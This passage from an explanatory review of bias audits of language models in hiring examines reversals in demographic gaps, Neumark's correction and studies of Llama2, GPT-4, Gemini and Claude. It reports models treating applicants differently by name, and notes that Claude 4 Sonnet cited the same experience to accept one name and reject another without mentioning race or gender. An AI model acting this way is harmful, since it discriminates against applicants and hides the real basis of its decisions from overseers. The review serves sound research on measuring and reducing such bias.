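Suppose an employer applies the same threshold to everyone and believes that Black and white applicants are equal on average, but the qualities a résumé doesn't show vary more among white applicants. A weak applicant gets in only if those qualities are unusually good, which happens more often among white applicants. A strong applicant fails only if they are unusually bad, which also happens more often among white applicants. An auditor who sent only weak résumés would therefore report discrimination against Black applicants, while one who sent only strong résumés would report the opposite.

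This mechanism can reverse a gap on its own. If one group also has a constant advantage *γ*, the reversal happens at a different point. With *σ* = 1 for the other group, the two acceptance rates are equal where *q* − *c* = *γ* / (*σ* − 1). For *γ* = 0.2 and *σ* = 1.5, both rates are 66% at that point. There is still only one such point, so the favoured group can change only once as quality rises.

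An analyst can apply the formula to a language model without assuming that the model has beliefs about anyone's hidden productivity. Dividing by *σ* scales the effect of every qualification by 1/*σ*, so compared with a group with *σ* = 1, a group with *σ* = 1.5 gets two-thirds of the benefit from a good description and two-thirds of the harm from a bad one. In an audit, a larger *σ* for a group means that the model's decisions react less to the same words when they appear under that group's names.

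#### Neumark's correction

An audit that uses only one level of quality cannot separate *σ* from *γ*, because either could produce the observed gap. Neumark showed that varying the applicants' qualifications solves this problem. In the example above, moving from weak to strong résumés raises (*q* − *c*)/*σ* by 2 for Black applicants and by 1.33 for White applicants, so *σ* is 1.5 times as large for White applicants. Both groups have the same acceptance rate at the threshold, so *γ* is zero and there is no discrimination in the usual sense.

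The method assumes that a given qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. An analyst with data on several qualifications can partly check this. If the groups differ only in *σ*, the ratio of the two groups' responses should be the same for experience, honours, computer skills and every other qualification. In simulations with no discrimination and the same 1.5 to 1 ratio of standard deviations, the ordinary analysis showed bias for or against Black applicants depending on the quality of the résumés, while the corrected analysis showed none.

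Neumark then reanalysed the experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had deliberately sent both stronger and weaker résumés. He estimated that the standard deviation, *σ*, was 1.15 to 1.41 times as large for Black applicants as for White applicants. Employers called back about 8% of all applicants, far below half, so a larger *σ* would have helped Black applicants and hidden some of the discrimination against them. The ordinary analysis put the penalty for a Black name at about 3 percentage points. Neumark estimated that the way employers valued the applicants accounted for a penalty of 5.4 to 9.0 points, and that the difference in *σ* offset part of it. However, none of the estimated ratios differed significantly from 1, so the data are also consistent with no difference in *σ*.

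In the underlying callback data, a better résumé raised the rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8% and the rate for Black names from 6.2% to 6.7%. The two increases differ by 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so chance could easily explain the difference, though readers often take it as evidence that employers reward qualifications less when the applicant is Black. White names had the higher callback rate at both levels, so the group these employers favoured did not change with résumé quality.

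#### Applying the model to Llama2-13b

Unequal response alone cannot explain the reversal in Llama2-13b. The phrase "somewhat qualified" should raise every group's acceptance rate if it implies better quality than the model's default, and lower every group's rate if it implies worse. But it raised White men's rate and lowered Black women's, which no values of *σ* can produce. The fall for Black women might be due to chance, but if their true rate did not change, White men's should not have changed either.

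Responses to the other descriptions also differ little between the groups. Between "not qualified" and "highly qualified", the log-odds of acceptance rose by 3.90 for White men and 3.94 for Black women. In Llama2-7b, the increases were 3.40 and 3.49. By Neumark's logic, *σ* is almost the same for both groups.

Because these rates combine 41 role options, the two groups' overall rates could move in opposite directions even though both groups would have to move in the same direction for any single job. For example, "somewhat qualified" could be better than the default for a software engineer and worse than the default for a cleaner, and the groups might respond differently in the two jobs. An and colleagues did not publish acceptance rates by job and qualification level together, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

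#### Unequal responses in later models

Unequal response fails as an explanation for Llama2-13b, but it does occur in Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had that model score 172,800 combinations of freelance software developers and projects on a ten-point scale. On average, Arabic and European male names received practically the same score. When the developer matched the project perfectly, Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than European names. But too little experience lowered scores for Arabic names by 0.071 points less than for European names, so among otherwise identical inexperienced applicants, Arabic names scored 0.045 points higher. A ceiling effect cannot explain this, since no score exceeded 9. The reversal is tiny compared with the 2.25 points that European applicants lost for inexperience, but it shows that an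 average gap near zero can hide gaps in both directions.

The same results show why one value of *σ* per group may be too simple. Gemini reacted less to inexperience under Arabic names, but its penalty for lacking a reputation on the freelance platform was 0.068 points larger. Wang, Shen and Thaler found similar unevenness across 20 models. The response to general skills was about 67% stronger for women than for men, but the responses to work experience and grades were only 4% and 2% stronger. A difference in *σ* would have changed all three by the same proportion.

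The stronger response to skills is large enough to change an audit's result. Women had an average advantage of about 0.12 in log-odds, and each standard deviation increase in general skills raised that advantage by about 0.13. An audit of candidates whose skills were one standard deviation below average would therefore show roughly no gender gap, and an audit of still weaker candidates might show one in favour of men.

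### Training that works in some prompts only

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. This post-training may include examples that discourage discrimination, but its effects may not extend to every kind of prompt.

The original training text may have left a model with a preference for White men, and later training may have added a stronger tendency in the opposite direction. If that tendency appears mainly when a prompt resembles the later training examples, the original preference will reappear in other prompts. The unspecified prompts contain almost nothing about the applicant except a name, so they look much like a test of discrimination. A sentence about qualifications makes the prompt look more like an ordinary hiring task. Under this explanation,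 the gap could change sign even if the added sentence left the average acceptance rate unchanged, which is compatible with the Llama2-13b result.

The post-training explanation would also fit many other results. If White men had led in the unspecified prompts and Black women had led at "somewhat qualified", someone could have argued that post-training affected only the model's responses to realistic prompts. The explanation is testable only if its proponents state in advance which prompts post-training should affect. An and colleagues tested only models that had already been through post-training, so their results cannot show what it changed.

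Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training greatly increased the advantages of female and Black candidates. But post-training can also change how strongly a model responds to qualifications. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which lists results for several open models before and after post-training, the largest of three coefficients for qualifications rose from 0.30 to 3.29 in Gemma 3 and from 0.03 to 2.83 in Granite 4. The base versions barely distinguished good applicants from bad ones, so they could hardly show a gap that depends on qualifications.

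Training can cause the unequal response, so the two are not always rival explanations. In the models Wang, Shen and Thaler studied, post-training more than tripled the extra return to general skills for female and Black candidates.

### The phrase "somewhat qualified"

When a recruiter writes "somewhat qualified" instead of "qualified", it implies that something is lacking. Whether the phrase is faint praise or a polite reason for rejection depends on what the reader expected. That may be why it lowered the average acceptance rate in Mistral, which accepted most applicants by default, and raised it in Llama2-7b, which accepted only about half.

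The phrase can produce a gap between groups only if the same model treats it differently depending on the name, for example as an endorsement of a White man but a reservation about a Black woman. This would be enough to explain the Llama2-13b results, where the phrase raised the rate for White men and lowered it for Black women. It would also explain why White men's lead in that model is larger with this phrase than at either of the other stated qualification levels.

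Unlike the threshold model, this explanation attributes the reversal to one phrase rather than to qualifications in general. An and colleagues used only one sentence for each qualification level, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The phrase explanation is also shallow, because it doesn't show why the phrase and the name interact. The training text may contain more hedged praise followed by rejection for some groups than for others, but nobody has checked this for the Llama2 models.

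### Human decisions about ambiguous candidates

People's bias can depend on how clear a candidate's qualifications are. In a psychology experiment from 1988–89, repeated ten years later, White participants made selection decisions about Black and White job candidates. They treated the two groups alike when the qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but discriminated against Black candidates when the right decision was ambiguous. The pattern was the same in both periods, although the later participants reported less prejudice. The experiment tested the theory of aversive racism, which holds that subtle bias can persist after open prejudice has declined.

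Llama2-13b shows a rather similar pattern across the three stated levels, with white men clearly ahead of Black women only at "somewhat qualified", the most ambiguous description. Part of this resemblance could come from the limits of the acceptance-rate scale. When nearly everyone accepts strong candidates and rejects weak ones, a constant bias shows up only for candidates in between. But this does not explain why Llama2-13b shows no clear gap at "highly qualified", where the average acceptance rate was 61% and left plenty of room for one.

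Both Llama2 models departed from the human pattern on unspecified prompts, which give no description of the applicant. These prompts are the most ambiguous, so a model that copied the human pattern should have favoured White men most strongly there, but both models favoured Black women.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could run most of the necessary tests on the original Mistral and Llama2 models and compare groups by how much each name's acceptance rate changes between conditions.

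The most useful experiment would be to test more descriptions, such as "qualified", "partly qualified", "meets six of the ten requirements" and a recruiter's rating from 1 to 10, and plot one group's acceptance rate against the other's. If the groups differ only in how strongly the model responds to quality, all the descriptions should fall on one smooth curve, with at most one point where the favoured group changes. If the phrase "somewhat qualified" is itself responsible, it should lie away from the curve while its near-synonyms lie on it. Plotting several jobs separately would also show whether the result comes from pooling rates across jobs.

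A second approach keeps the description fixed and changes how selective the employer is, for example by specifying one vacancy or twenty. This moves the threshold *c* instead of the quality *q*. Under unequal response, the favoured group should change as the overall acceptance rate passes a certain level. Under a constant bias, the same group should stay favoured, though the gap should shrink as the acceptance rate nears 0% or 100%.

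To test the guessing explanation, researchers could add a sentence to the unspecified prompts that has no information about quality, such as the day the application arrived. If Black women lead in those prompts because information about quality is missing, the irrelevant sentence should not change that. If the lead disappears, the bareness of the prompt is the more likely cause, which would favour the explanation based on training. Researchers could also ask the model, in a separate session, to estimate how qualified each applicant is from the name alone. If the guessing explanation is right, both Llama2 models should give higher estimates for Black women. These estimates would only be suggestive, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what determines its hiring emails.

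Chupilkin considers the cause of the gaps in newer models an open question and suggests comparing models at different stages of training. The useful stages for studying the reversal are those where a model already responds to qualifications but has not finished its fairness training. A pure base model may show no reversal simply because it barely reacts to the description.

Researchers can also look for the cause inside a model. Wang, Shen and Thaler changed one demographic label in a prompt and measured, at each layer of the network, how far the change pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. In Olmo-3-32B, post-training barely changed the effect of gender and race in the early layers, but in the later layers it pushed towards female and Black candidates. Researchers could repeat the measurement with names instead of labels, once with "somewhat qualified" in the prompt and once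 without. If the phrase reverses the name's effect at a particular layer, they would know where in the network to look.

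## What happens when the prompt gives résumés, numbers or hiring rules instead of a label

An employer's prompt is more likely to contain a résumé and a job description, perhaps with a rule about how many people to interview, than a label such as "somewhat qualified". The model then has to judge how good the applicant is. An and colleagues didn't include résumés, job descriptions or interview rules in their prompts, so the reversal they found might occur only with labels.

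Adding their label "somewhat qualified" to an unspecified prompt gives the model information about the applicant, while changing the label to "highly qualified" improves the applicant. Later researchers mostly tested these two changes separately, by adding detail about the same person or by making the person's record better or worse. Some also made the employer stricter, which the labels did not do.

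### More detail about the same person

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice about a named person in 14 situations, such as buying a house from the person or making a salary offer. Each situation had three versions, for a total of 42 templates. The shortest version gave little more than the name and the task, the next added a description, and the longest also included a relevant number, such as an estimated price. They ran every prompt 100 times with each of 40 names and collected 168,000 answers. They assumed that a model might rely more on stereotypes when it had little other information, so the gaps between names should have shrunk as the prompts grew longer.

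In the house prompts, the user wants to buy a house from the named person and asks what initial offer to make. A higher offer is better for the seller. The description gives the house's size, age and location (Austin, Texas), and the number is an estimated value of $500,000. The table shows GPT-4's average suggested offers.

| Version of the prompt | Male sellers | Female sellers | Men minus women | White sellers | Black sellers | White minus Black |
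|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | $372,145 | $327,982 | +$44,163 | $348,488 | $351,640 | −$3,152 |
| With description | $283,536 | $294,703 | −$11,167 | $302,528 | $275,710 | +$26,818 |
| With description and estimated value | $449,562 | $449,525 | +$37 | $449,675 | $449,412 | +$263 |

The description reversed the gender gap for both races. Black men went from $63,900 ahead of Black women to $9,950 behind, and White men went from $24,425 ahead of White women to $12,384 behind. The confidence intervals for men and women do not overlap in either version, but they appear to treat all 2,000 answers per gender as independent, even though each gender had only 20 names.

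The same description produced a racial gap of nearly $27,000 where there had been no clear gap before. Salinas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 made different assumptions about otherwise identical houses. Some of its answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. The extra detail gave the model something else to guess about, and the gap grew, although the simple theory of statistical discrimination predicts that more evidence will shrink it.

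The reversal did not occur with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which suggested higher offers to women in all three versions, by $8,862, $3,160 and $2,119.

The hiring prompts asked what salary to offer an applicant. In the description, the applicant had three years of experience, and the number was the applicant's previous salary. The next table shows the gaps in GPT-4's average offers, calculated from the published averages.

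| Job and comparison | Name only | With experience | With experience and previous salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard: men minus women | +$256 | +$251 | −$198 |
| Software developer: men minus women | +$1,035 | +$895 | −$76 |
| Lawyer: men minus women | +$3,638 | +$5,235 | −$605 |
| Security guard: White minus Black | +$315 | −$424 | −$76 |
| Software developer: White minus Black | −$1,340 | −$30 | −$20 |
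| Lawyer: White minus Black | −$527 | +$2,110 | −$340 |

Stating the experience widened the gender gap for lawyers, left it almost unchanged for security guards and narrowed it slightly for software developers. The racial gap changed even less consistently. For security guards, a small White lead became a small Black lead. For lawyers, the change went the other way, and White men's lead over Black women grew from $3,110 to $7,345. Testing only one of these jobs would therefore have led to wrong conclusions about the others.

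Including the previous salary in the prompt removed nearly all of these differences. The largest remaining gap was $605 on an offer of about $129,000, or less than half a per cent. Women were offered slightly more than men in all three jobs, which reversed the gender gap, but the differences were too small to matter to an applicant.

#### Why numbers usually closed the gap

In most of the situations, the number in the prompt almost entirely determined GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 suggested about 90% of the estimated house value to everyone. In a chess prompt, the named player was rated 1800 and the opponent 1600. The standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, and GPT-4's average was exactly that for every group. When the prompt only described the player's skill, GPT-4 had put men's chance of winning at 0.85 and women's at 0.79. The sports prompts asked where a new athlete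 would rank. When they included a range of 40th to 50th for similar players, GPT-4 gave every athlete the same rank.

Adding a fundraising total to the prompt created a racial gap in GPT-4's predictions for one election. GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates for Chicago's city council the same average chance of winning, about 43%, with or without a short biography. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages became 45% for Black candidates and 52% for White ones. Fundraising totals in the mayoral and Senate prompts produced no racial gap of more than about one percentage point. Salinas and colleagues conclude that numbers remove the gap in most situations. Because a fundraising total does not determine who will win an election, the exception suggests that numbers help most when they largely determine the answer.

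A model can also treat a number the same way for every applicant and still produce unequal results. Every applicant in the salary test had the same previous salary. If an employer has paid a real applicant less because of her gender, a model that bases its offer on her last salary will repeat the difference, and a test that changes only the name will not detect it.

#### Shortened résumés

*JobFair* instead shortened real résumés, which did not detectably change the gender gap in most of the models it tested. Shortening a résumé removes information about an applicant but does not make the applicant less qualified, so this result does not support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that their findings might apply to résumés of different quality. The test also included few weak applicants, because professional résumé writers had written all 300 originals, which were detailed and of high quality.

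*JobFair* also distinguished two kinds of bias. Level bias is a difference in average outcomes between groups. Spread bias is a difference in how much their outcomes vary, which would make one group's chances less predictable. Wang and colleagues found no spread bias in any model, so the bias against men that they reported was all level bias.

The absence of spread bias does not rule out a stronger response to one gender's qualifications, because the method could not have detected it. The model scored three versions of each résumé (male, female and no stated gender), and the researchers ranked the three scores before comparing the genders. The following scores are invented.

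| Résumé | Female version | No stated gender | Male version | Women's rank | Men's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Weak | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Women's scores differ by four points between the two résumés and men's by only two, so the model responds more strongly to women's qualifications. Women score higher than men on the strong résumé, and the order reverses completely on the weak one. But both genders have an average rank of 2, and their ranks vary by the same amount, so tests on the ranks would detect neither level bias nor spread bias in a sample with equal numbers of strong and weak résumés like these.

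### Better and worse records

The most direct way to check the label result is to improve or weaken the applicant's record and measure the gap each time. The freelancer study by Hoffmann and colleagues comes closest to this. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining skills, experience, reputation, daily rate and other details, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. The design is full factorial, meaning every value of one attribute occurs with every value of the others. Names are therefore not correlated with experience or skill, and the analyst can directly measure how much more or less a qualification counts with one kind of name than with another.

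The tiny reversal between Arabic and European names, which depended on the developer's experience, came from this design. Random variation in the model's answers is a minor concern, because repeating the same prompt changed the score in only 2.48% of cases. The choice of names is a bigger concern, because Hoffmann and colleagues' margins of error account only for variation across the 16 project descriptions, not for the chance that other Arabic or European names would have produced different results.

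#### Removing required qualifications

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used a simpler method with newer models. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement and no more. They then made weaker versions by removing the evidence for up to three required qualifications, such as database experience for a software engineer. Four models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. In every model, removing three qualifications lowered the average score for at least 13 of the 14 jobs.

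The name test added first names to the complete résumé and to the version without the three qualifications. The names were typical of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, with 40 male and 40 female names for each, and all 45 pairs of these ten groups were compared. Of the four models, only Nemotron-3-Ultra had significant differences, 29 in total. For example, its median score for one surgeon's résumé was 85 under South Asian women's names and 78 under Hispanic men's names.

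This experiment could have tested the reversal, but the published results do not show whether it occurred. Roy and colleagues analysed the two versions of the résumé separately but reported only a combined count of 29 differences. They do not say how many came from the complete résumés or whether the same groups led on both versions. Nemotron's gaps may have shrunk, grown or reversed when the qualifications were removed.

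They also compared Indian surnames typical of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. Group averages did not differ significantly, but results for some individual names diverged sharply when the résumé was weaker.

| Model and job | Applicant | Score on complete résumé | Score on weaker résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
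| GPT-OSS-120B, IT | Pooja Nadar (protected group) | 85 | 55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, IT | Pooja Duraisamy | 85 | 78 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal post | Sneha Yadav (protected group) | 88 | 78 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal post | Sneha Jha | 88 | 55 |

Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and with 80 names tested on every résumé, some large differences are likely to occur by chance. The examples also go in both directions, so they do not show bias against a caste. But they raise the possibility that a model reacts more to individual names when an applicant is borderline. Researchers could test this by comparing how much scores vary across names on the complete résumé and on the weaker one. Group averages would miss the effect if some names in a group gained and others lost.

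#### Choosing between two applicants

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés for the same job. In the unequal pairs, one applicant had all of the other's qualifications plus one, two or three more, and was therefore the correct choice. In the equal pairs, both résumés described the same qualifications in different words, and the correct response was to decline to choose.

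The models chose the better applicant more often when the difference in qualifications was larger. When one applicant had one extra qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. With three extra qualifications, it chose correctly in 98% to 99%. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in only 44% to 50% of pairs with one extra qualification. For most models, nearly all the errors were refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker applicant.

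Castleman and colleagues then measured how often each group received too favourable a result. They counted an unequal pair if the weaker applicant belonged to the group and the model failed to choose the stronger one, and an equal pair if the model chose the group's applicant when it should have declined to choose.

| Group | Unequal pairs, race and gender shown by name | Equal pairs, shown by name | Equal pairs, shown by an award or membership |
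|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 46% | 12% | 25% |
| Black men | 44% | 11% | 24% |
| White women | 42% | 11% | 22% |
| White men | 39% | 10% | 14% |

White men benefited least from errors in all three columns, whether or not the applicants were equally qualified. In the two columns based on names, the gap between Black women and White men is seven points for unequally qualified pairs and two points for equally qualified pairs, but these sizes are hard to compare because only the first figure counts refusals to choose.

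One racial gap changed direction because the permitted answers changed, not the qualifications. Given equally qualified software engineers, the models tended to favour Black applicants when they had to choose one, but chose White applicants more often than Black ones when they could decline.

These pairs also test something slightly different from the label experiment, namely whether a name can outweigh a difference between two applicants. They do not show whether models favour one group among strong applicants and another among weak ones. Castleman and colleagues could have come closer to testing this by varying the quality of both résumés together, so that some equal pairs had two strong applicants and others had two weak ones.

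### Company details and stricter rules

An employer can also change the decision without changing the résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the racial gap averaged two points or less in every model tested.

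The researchers then added to the prompt the name of a company, such as Meta, with its locations and a long description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in acceptance rates appeared in every model, and on average they favoured Black and female applicants. Mistral Small 24B had the largest average racial gap, accepting 34% of White and 46% of Black applicants. With one wording of the instruction, its gap reached 15 percentage points. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those passages were not the main cause.

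The company description also made the models more selective, although it contained no hiring quota. The overall acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% for Mistral and from 86% to 54% for Google's Gemma-3 12B. These two had the largest gaps of the four open models. In the other two, acceptance rates stayed at about 80% or above, and the racial gap was below four points. High acceptance rates may therefore have hidden some of the bias in the simple prompts, but they were not the whole explanation, because Mistral's racial gap also grew in log-odds, from 0.17 to 0.49.

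#### The effect of the "top 10%" rule

Some prompts told the model to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10% of the profession. Karvonen and Marks tested the effect of this rule on three models by comparing prompts with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Both versions used Meta's description and asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions against bias.

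| Model | Acceptance rate, without and with the rule | White minus Black, without and with | Men minus women, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84%, 62% | −2.7, −7.7 | +0.2, −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87%, 47% | −0.2, −7.2 | −1.0, −7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80%, 20% | −3.8, −4.6 | −3.8, −7.8 |

All the models became much more selective, though none came close to accepting only 10%. The rule clearly created a racial gap in Gemini, which had shown almost none before. Karvonen and Marks say the other two models also had no measurable bias until the rule was added. That description fits GPT-4o poorly, because its racial gap was nearly as large without the rule.

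Measuring the gaps in log-odds shows how much of the change came from moving away from the ceiling. On this scale, the racial gap went from −0.01 to −0.29 in Gemini, from −0.20 to −0.33 in Claude and from −0.24 to −0.29 in GPT-4o. The rule itself therefore had a large effect on the racial gap in Gemini, a moderate one in Claude and hardly any in GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's gender gap roughly doubled, from −0.24 to −0.49.

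The General Motors prompts all combined the company's description with the rule, so their results cannot separate the two effects. The average racial gaps with these prompts were between 2.5 and 6 points, again in favour of Black applicants.

The comparison with Meta's description nearly tests unequal response by making the employer stricter. In each of the three models, the racial gap kept its direction while acceptance rates ranged from 87% down to 20%. Claude's gender gap changed sign, but it started at 0.2 points, which is too close to zero to count as a male lead. A reversal might still occur at some other acceptance rate. Within this range, the results look more like a preference in one direction that became easier to see when the decision was less certain.

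Claude 4 Sonnet used the same work experience to justify accepting an applicant under one name and rejecting the applicant under another. The résumé described about 20 years of military IT work, and the prompt allowed 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model accepted the applicant and described the skills as transferable. Under the name Todd Baker, it rejected the applicant, partly because the experience was mostly in government and the military. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which this model's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and the model never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

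They also reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 points by finding the patterns of internal activity that track race and gender and setting them to a neutral midpoint.

### How closely these results match the reversal with labels

When the prompt contained résumés, none of these experiments showed a reversal in acceptance rates comparable to the one between White men and Black women in Llama2-13b.

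The strongest similar result comes from GPT-4's advice on house prices, where adding a description to a bare prompt turned a large male advantage into a smaller female one. The step from no label to "somewhat qualified" also added information to a bare prompt. But the GPT-4 result concerned a price, came from one version of the model, and did not recur with GPT-4o. In hiring, the racial gap in salary offers to security guards changed by about $740 on an offer of $28,000. When researchers varied the applicant's quality instead, the only reversal was a tiny one in the freelancer study.

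These studies did not find a larger reversal, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because few of them looked for one. Only the freelancer study varied the quality of the record and reported how the gap changed. None of the studies varied a borrower's credit score, so they do not show what would happen in lending.

Karvonen and Marks have released their data, which could answer part of the question because their résumés differ in quality. Other researchers could use one set of runs to sort the résumés by how often a model accepts them, regardless of the name on them, and another set to measure the racial gap among the stronger and weaker résumés. This would test for a reversal without requiring new labels.

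The results with numbers suggest why "somewhat qualified" might produce larger gaps than the other labels. GPT-4's gaps nearly vanished when a price or rating almost determined the answer, but they often persisted or grew when the model still had to interpret the information. "Highly qualified" and "not qualified" also come close to determining the answer. "Somewhat qualified" leaves the decision open, much as a résumé does, even though it too sounds like a verdict.

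## How identity cues, wording and the form of the question also move the gap

In Llama2-13b, adding "somewhat qualified" to the prompt moved the gap between White men and Black women by 8.2 percentage points. To judge whether that is a lot, an auditor needs to know how far the gap moves when other parts of the prompt change. Signalling race differently, rewording the instruction or reordering the applicants might move it just as far.

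Some changes to the prompt should not affect the gap. Reversing the order of two résumés, for example, leaves the employer's decision the same, so any resulting change in the gap is measurement error. Other changes give the model a different decision to make. A model might favour women when deciding whom to hire and men when deciding what to pay, and accurate audits of the two decisions would then give opposite results.

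### Names, dialect, past conversations and labels

Most audits signal race with a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues compared names with three other cues. They used questions that people might ask a chatbot: whether a symptom needs a doctor, what starting salary to request, and whether someone has broken the law. The cues signaled the race or gender of the user asking for advice, and the right answer never depended on either.

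The researchers gave names and explicit labels in a line of stored memory, for example that the user's name was Tyrone or that the user was a Black male. For the dialect cue, they translated the question into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. For the fourth cue, they placed an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a Black or White user before the question. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts.

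They first measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue. If two cues for Black users worked the same way, these changes would have a correlation near 1. The correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of names, 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. However, the changes under Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so the name lists may agree mostly because adding any name has a similar effect. This makes their agreement less reassuring for audits that use names.

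The researchers then divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so that 1 meant equal treatment. They tested three models on three tasks. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine combinations. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the racial ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 depending on the cue.

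These reversals are real but small. Changing the cue never moved the racial ratio by more than 0.09 within a case. By comparison, the phrase "somewhat qualified" lowered Black women's acceptance rate in Llama2-13b from 1.14 to 0.89 times White men's. In Mistral, it lowered the ratio only from 1.01 to 0.97, which is less than many of the cue changes moved it. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

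Tonneau and colleagues also estimate that an audit with a single cue would get the direction of the racial gap wrong in 32.4% of comparisons, and that of the gender gap in 22.6%. This probably overstates how often the direction would be wrong, because some of the disagreements between cues are presumably between a gap and no clear gap. In two of the racial cases, five of the eight cues disagreed with the majority, which would be impossible if every cue had to favour one group or the other.

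Different cues may give different results partly because models do not always connect them with race. The researchers asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue that each model attributed to a Black user.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
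| Name (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Past conversation (two collections) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Dialect produced larger racial gaps in OLMo2 than in either of the other models, even though OLMo2 never attributed the dialect prompts to a Black user. It may have been responding to the grammar and vocabulary without connecting them to race. A Black user who writes in that dialect gets different advice whether or not the model infers race, but an auditor could not assume that the model would also change its advice for a Black user with a distinctive name.

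### Rewording the same question

Researchers knew before the current generation of chatbots that small edits could change a bias score. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded published test sentences by changing tenses, swapping active and passive voice, and substituting synonyms, while keeping roughly the same meaning. For RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, these edits changed the bias measures by anywhere from a fall of 81% to a rise of 162%.

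The 162% is the rise in the share of negative traits that the model associated more strongly with men than with women. That share was 21% with the original sentence, which joined a person to a trait with the word "is", and averaged 55% over the edited versions. It was 71% when "was" replaced "is", and 3% when "can be described as" did. The 81% is the fall in the size of a gender gap that went from −0.037 to +0.007, so the gap also changed direction.

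Their test of emotional tone suggests that the gap is more stable. Of 40 edited templates, 13 gave a different statistical result from the original. In 12 of those, the gap changed between significant and non-significant, which is weak evidence that the gap itself changed. Only one edit produced a significant gap in the opposite direction.

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, repeated the exercise with 12 larger models, including Llama2. They used 2,016 multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes, such as which of two people was the secretary. Only some of the passages accompanying the questions gave the answer. The nine prompt formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters.

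When the passage gave the answer, the bias score was the model's accuracy on questions with a stereotyped answer minus its accuracy on those with the opposite answer. This score differed by 13 to 34 percentage points between the most and least biased formats, depending on the model. The ranking of the models also changed between formats. With four worked examples in the prompt, the largest difference for any model fell to 21 points, and the difference for Llama2-13b fell from 34 to 8.

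A difference of 34 points is four times the shift that "somewhat qualified" produced in Llama2-13b. But most of these models could barely do the task. Even with the worked examples, eight of the 12 were right on only 33% to 38% of the questions whose answers were in the passage, and guessing among three options would give 33%. When a model is nearly guessing, the format can easily change its answers.

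The scoring method can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Hida and colleagues took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a slight change in probability could change the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from this kind of rigid scoring. When another language model judged the answers, performance varied much less across templates. That study measured performance, not bias, but an audit that reduces a long answer to one word has the same weakness.

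Rewording can still matter in systems that perform the task well. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (2025) found that informal wording lowered bias scores, by up to 8.33% in Llama2-13b. But the largest figures come from older language tests rather than hiring decisions, so they may overstate the effect of swapping in a synonym in a résumé audit.

An auditor can also choose prompt wordings that make bias tests agree. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, compared three published bias tests on ten models and found an average correlation of only 0.3 for gender bias. They then paraphrased the test prompts and searched for the combinations that made the tests agree most, which raised the correlation to 0.90. Because they selected the prompts for agreement, the higher figure shows how much wording can change the correlation, and is not evidence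 that the tests measure the same thing.

### Prompts that look like a test

Some rewordings make the purpose of the test more obvious. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured which pronoun each model preferred for that person. Some prompts mentioned gender. Some contained an instruction or question, while others were ordinary text for the model to continue.

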